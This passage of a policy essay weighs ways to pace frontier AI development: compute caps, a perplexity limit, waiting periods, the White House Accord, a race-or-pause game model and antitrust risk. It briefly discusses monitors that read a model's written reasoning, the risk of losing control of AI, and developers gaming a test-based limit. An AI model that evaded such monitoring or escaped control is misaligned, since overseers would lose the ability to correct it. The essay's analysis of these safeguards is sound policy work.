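Llorente-Saguer and colleagues also changed the rule for ties under the cap of 53. When the weaker player won every tie instead of half of them, that player's average bid rose from 17.5 to 31.2, while the stronger player's fell from 35.2 to 27.0. The total of their bids again didn't change significantly. They found that the stronger player was more easily discouraged than the theory predicts.

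Theory seems to predict the direction of an effect better than its size. In *Experimental Research on Contests*, Sheremeta (2018) finds that people commonly spend more than predicted, but that they respond to most rule changes as predicted. The evidence also differs by type of contest. *A Survey of Experimental Research on Contests, All-Pay Auctions and Tournaments* (Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2014) treats tournaments, in which players' measured performance depends partly on luck, as a separate group. Average effort in tournaments is close to what theory predicts, according to Sheremeta's earlier review. If success in AI works more like a tournament, developers may overspend less than players in the other experiments.

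### How far does the comparison with AI go?

Formula One and the naval treaties limited things that outsiders could at least partly see. Every team's car appears in public at each race, and a battleship takes years to build in a shipyard. Japan still hid the size of the *Yamato*. AI data centers are also large and visible, but a developer can switch a chip from serving customers to research without any outward sign. The FIA can check Formula One teams' simulations more easily because teams run them on declared hardware and can show inspectors the exact shape they tested.

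The FIA also writes the rules, checks the teams' accounts and controls entry to the championship. A team that rejects the caps has no equivalent competition to join. No body had such authority over the naval treaties' signatories, and Japan could leave with two years' notice. A national AI regulator would have considerable power over the developers in its own country but little over foreign ones.

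In none of the three cases could one competitor bring disaster on all the others just by moving too fast. A faster racing car doesn't endanger teams that aren't racing, and a losing bid in a laboratory experiment costs only the bidder. Larger fleets may have made war more likely, but no navy risked destroying every country by completing a ship. In the experiments, players could only bid their money or keep it, so the results can show whether a cap reduces spending, but not whether a developer would use the savings for safety.

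The cases suggest that a cap's effect on safety depends partly on whether safety counts toward the limit. Formula One excludes health and safety costs from its spending cap, so paying for them doesn't reduce what a team may spend on the car. The naval treaties counted weight whatever its purpose, so a ton of steel added to make a ship more stable left a ton less for guns. A cap on total compute would work like the naval limits, because safety research would use up part of the allowance. A cap on the share of compute devoted to capabilities research would be more like Formula One's exemption.

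## Would developers keep to a limit, and who would gain from it?

Racing teams and navies accepted their limits together, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed part of their work unilaterally while rivals kept releasing models. Both companies now want limits that would bind everyone, though neither has proposed a cap on compute.

### What happened when developers held back alone

OpenAI twice paused some of its training after its own controls failed. In August, after the Hugging Face attack, it stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model practices tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). After another incident on September 20, it paused training and testing of its most capable models and said it would resume training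 only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

Anthropic's delay had no such trigger. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January and will wait longer if its safety and security work isn't ready. The delay let it move staff to security, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

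How much a six-week delay hurts a developer depends on how strongly a lead affects the chance of winning. Suppose two developers are level and one falls six weeks behind. If a one-month lead raises the chance of winning from 50 to 73 percent, as in the earlier example of a winning curve, the delayed developer's chance drops to 20 percent. On the much flatter curve in Gan's model, it drops only to 47 percent.

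Anthropic told investors in its October prospectus that it was delaying a new base model by more than a month, but outsiders can't easily confirm this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The post still accepts that something did move, because a false statement in the prospectus could bring legal penalties. It is less clear what Anthropic did with the chips. If it used them for experiments on better methods, the delay worked like a temporary run cap and slowed its research very little.

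Rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's second pause. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic released two more models on November 9, while delaying the next one.

These dates don't show whether anyone slowed down in response. A model released in November reflects decisions made months earlier, so a rival could have postponed its next training run without any visible change in its releases. Similarly, OpenAI had measured GPT-6.2 and a stronger internal model by late November, but it could have done most of their pretraining before the September pause. A rival that did slow down might also have been reacting to the security incidents rather than to another company's restraint.

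Gan's model suggests that if one developer held back permanently, its rivals would slow down a little, but its restraint would achieve less than a third of what a common rule would. Testing this on real companies would require knowing when each large run started and how much compute went into research before and after the pause. Audited compute reports would supply the compute figures.

### The limits that companies propose

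Amodei's first pacing essay, in September, proposed three steps. Companies would give embedded evaluators employee-like access, democratic governments and industry would jointly control the pace of AI, and the United States would seek an agreement with China while keeping its export controls. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, added an outline for legislation that includes a speed limit on AI systems that help build their successors. Eight days before that essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a different kind of limit.

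#### A limit on how well a model predicts

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests measuring progress by perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Write p for the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(p) over all the tokens in a test

If p is always 0.5, log-perplexity is 0.69 and perplexity is 2, so the model is as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss. OpenAI measures its base models, which have finished pretraining but not the later stages, on a sample of its own code that it keeps out of training.

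The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* lists the abilities that appeared as OpenAI's scores fell. The middle column shows each score as a typical (geometric average) probability, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Probability given to the right token | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
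| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Not yet known, but Pachocki expects new abilities |

Developers would agree not to go below a certain score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. One condition might be that they first replace today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behavior. Pachocki wants such a limit soon because he thinks AI could produce a wave of advances in pretraining as early as 2027.

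Better training methods wouldn't weaken a limit on perplexity the way they weaken a cap on FLOP. A developer that matched GPT-4 with a tenth of the compute would still have a model that scored 0.91. But perplexity doesn't measure what a model gains after pretraining. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved enormously over those years, mostly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

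The scores are also hard to compare across companies. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, and the values of −ln(p) for the page add up to 120 for each model. One developer's software splits the page into 120 tokens, so its model scores 1.0. The other's splits it into 150 shorter tokens, so its model scores 0.8. If scores below 0.9 were banned, only the second model would be illegal. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, but developers would still need a common test, and a model trained on more code will do better on a test made of code.

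A shared limit would give a developer near it a reason to make its model score badly. The developer could remove material resembling the test from the training data, perhaps with little loss of general ability. An independent body would therefore have to keep the test secret and change it often. OpenAI has had no such reason to lower its own scores, but Zvi reports that it admits its test sample is small.

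Pachocki acknowledges most of these weaknesses, according to Mint's *Explained*. He hasn't proposed a first limit or a starting date. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that nobody has decided who would verify that developers had met the safety condition.

#### A wait before a new model helps build the next

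Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new frontier model to make future models more capable. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which exempts safety work.

A fixed wait slows development proportionally more as AI research speeds up. Suppose each generation of models needs the help of the one before. If building a model takes 180 days, a 75-day wait lengthens the cycle to 255 days, an increase of 42 percent. If automation cuts the building time to 30 days, the same wait lengthens the cycle to 105 days, an increase of 250 percent. However fast the work became, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, a 60-day wait about six, and Anthropic's 14-day wait about 26.

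These ceilings limit developers only if they need the newest model, and, as with AI Futures Project's nine-month wait, an older model might do nearly as well. Anthropic also decides for itself which work counts as safety work and is therefore exempt. Independent evaluators could check its decisions, but Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

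The two proposals leave developers free to do things that a compute cap would restrict, and the reverse is also true:

| Rule | What it limits | What can still grow | What an inspector has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run cap | FLOP in one training run | Experiments and better methods | The size of each run, and hidden chips |
| Share cap | Compute for capabilities research | Total compute and customer use | The purpose of each job |
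| Perplexity limit | How well a base model predicts text | Compute, and abilities added after pretraining | The model's score on a common test |
| Waiting period | How soon a new model helps with research | Compute, the size of runs, and work by older models | Which model does each research job |

Combining a perplexity limit with a run cap could address some of the weaknesses each has alone. The run cap would count the compute used for reinforcement learning, which a perplexity score doesn't measure. If a developer used better methods to get a stronger model from a permitted run, the perplexity limit would still restrict it.

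### Could the White House Accord carry such a limit?

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives the six companies that signed it a place to discuss a common limit. It commits each company to four layers of controls and audits. The company monitors its models' abilities and behavior during training and use, and an internal team checks that these controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator does its own assessment. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

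None of these controls limits speed or compute, so a company could pass every audit while developing AI as fast as its chips allowed. The controls might still slow it down if an audit found a serious problem, but the company would decide how long to stop.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or require a single method of testing, so two companies could meet its terms with very different checks. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a passage saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

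The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wants to use those meetings to discuss perplexity, according to Mint. A waiting period might fit the accord's structure better, because a company could adopt it as an internal control and have its auditor check the records. But Google, Meta and Nvidia would have to agree, and Nvidia would probably resist any standard that reduced demand for the chips it sells to the others.

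### Would Chinese developers catch up?

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that US developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. ChinaTalk estimates a lead of six to seven months, at the lower end of that range. Anthropic's six-week delay equals 12 to 23 percent of a 6-to-12-month lead, and a long slowdown could use up all of it.

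How quickly the American lead disappears depends on how much Chinese developers learn from American ones. Suppose Chinese developers are nine months behind, and American developers work at half speed for a year. If Chinese developers continue at full speed, they gain six months and end the year three months behind. But if half of their progress comes from American models and methods, and that half also slows to half speed, they advance at three quarters speed. They then gain only three months and end the year six months behind.

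This reply is weaker in the short run, because followers can keep learning from models and papers that are already available. It also weakens as followers catch up, because they have less left to copy.

Amodei would protect the United States' lead by keeping advanced chips out of China, and he supports three bills that would tighten those controls. Zvi agrees that the United States has room for some delay, and thinks its lead is larger than Amodei suggests when measured by the ability to advance the frontier rather than follow it. Neither gives a figure for how much time export controls would add. The controls don't apply to models whose weights are already public, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* asks whether developers of such models would accept a perplexity limit at all.

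### When would each country want a joint halt?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* disputes the usual assumption behind objections about China, that a country does best by racing whatever its rival does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose to race toward superintelligence or to pause. A state that wins while racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, which would be a disaster for both states. A state that wins while pausing has no such risk. A safe win has a payoff of 1, and a disaster has a payoff of −C.

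Suppose the states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and luck plays only a small part. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning and expects 0.5. If one then races, its chance of winning rises to 82 percent, and it expects

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C)

This comes to 0.57 when C is 1, so the state races, and to 0.45 when C is 2, so the state keeps to the pause. The two choices are equal when C is about 1.6, meaning a disaster is 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

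A state that expects its rival to race needs a much stronger reason to pause. It would still race at a C of 2, and would pause whatever its rival did only if C were above 8.9. Between these values, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, so the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other.

The formulas in the paper give these ranges for C:

| Situation | Only a race is stable | Either is stable | Only a joint pause is stable |
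|---|---|---|---|
| Equal states, winner takes all | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| The same, but luck matters twice as much | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| Equal states, loser of a safe race gets 0.3 | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |
| Leader wins four times in five at equal speed, winner takes all | Below 2.9 | None | Above 3.1 |

In the last row, the leader pauses and the laggard races when C is between 2.9 and 3.1. Above that range, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard's best reply is to pause too. Trust matters less than between equals, but the disaster has to be worse before a joint pause is possible.

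The "pause" in this model is closer to slow, careful development than to a moratorium, because one state still wins the full prize even when both pause. A state that expected a pause to delay the prize by decades would value pausing less. Roussel and colleagues base the assumed 15 percent risk of disaster on surveys of AI researchers. With a 5 percent risk, a joint pause between equal states could hold only if C were at least 2.9, up from 1.6.

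Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements, opinion polls and new safety institutes to argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. This evidence shows concern, but doesn't measure how bad a government thinks a disaster would be compared with the benefit of winning. One of their examples is Biden's executive order, which Trump had revoked more than a year before the paper appeared.

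The paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer-reviewed. Two of its co-authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until people can build it safely. The model treats each state as a single decision-maker that chooses only once. It also covers countries, not companies. A company would bear only a small part of the harm from a disaster and might race when its own government would prefer to pause.

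### Would a limit protect the companies that ask for it?

Anthropic began trading on the stock market 11 days before Amodei published his legislative plan. Critics think the company would benefit from freezing the race while it is ahead. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) said in June that a pause by competitors would be convenient for a developer already earning billions, because its revenue would continue.

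Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that established developers can afford large legal teams and would end up writing the rules, which would keep newcomers out. He also complains that Amodei's plan, which would give officials great power over AI, doesn't explain how to keep them honest. A fixed waiting period would leave officials little discretion, but the power to extend it would give them much more.

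Whether a limit protects incumbents depends on its design. If a rule capped capabilities research at 15 percent of a developer's chips, a newcomer with 50,000 chips and no customers could use only 7,500 for that research and would have to find another use for the other 42,500. An established developer could earn money by using its remaining chips to serve customers. Exempting small developers would remove most of this disadvantage, although the cap would apply once the newcomer outgrew the exemption.

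A run cap or a perplexity limit would hurt the leader more than its rivals, because they could catch up to the ceiling. Developers at the ceiling would then compete more on price, products and customer relationships, which would favor those that already have many users. A waiting period would hurt the leader most if its newest model was much better at research than anyone else's.

Some of what Amodei asks for would be inconvenient for an incumbent. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company that only wanted protection from competition would more likely ask for a single national rule and immunity for anyone who followed it. Anthropic's motives may still be selfish, but a rule could reduce the danger even if its supporters profited from it.

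The stock market's reaction is inconclusive. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay made headlines, but Tech Trenches notes that a major index provider was adding the company to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares.

### May competitors agree to slow down?

As Holland & Knight warned, an agreement among competitors to slow down could break antitrust law. A joint promise not to train models beyond a certain perplexity score would be such an agreement. The accord's meetings don't remove the risk, because the president's signature on a voluntary statement doesn't change antitrust law.

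A good purpose may not be enough to defend an agreement under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Developers that agreed to slow down would make a similar argument, though they could point to far greater potential harm.

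European law has also treated agreements to limit technical progress as cartels. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal standard. A court might treat a pacing agreement differently because it would be meant to protect the public, whereas the carmakers' agreement left the public with dirtier air. Even so, few companies would want to enter an agreement that might get them sued.

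Developers could lower the legal risk by agreeing only on how to measure perplexity and letting each choose its own limit. Competitors often set technical standards together, and courts usually judge such standards by their actual effects. But without a common limit, a cautious developer would again be holding back alone.

A law would set a common limit without an agreement between companies. The Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors may jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. Amodei's waiting period would be set by law, while Pachocki's limits would begin as commitments among developers, which would face more legal risk unless Congress or regulators adopted them.

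Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that they have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. The Democrats' victories in the November midterm elections made some kind of AI law more likely, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. But Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI development, and he can veto bills until January 2029.
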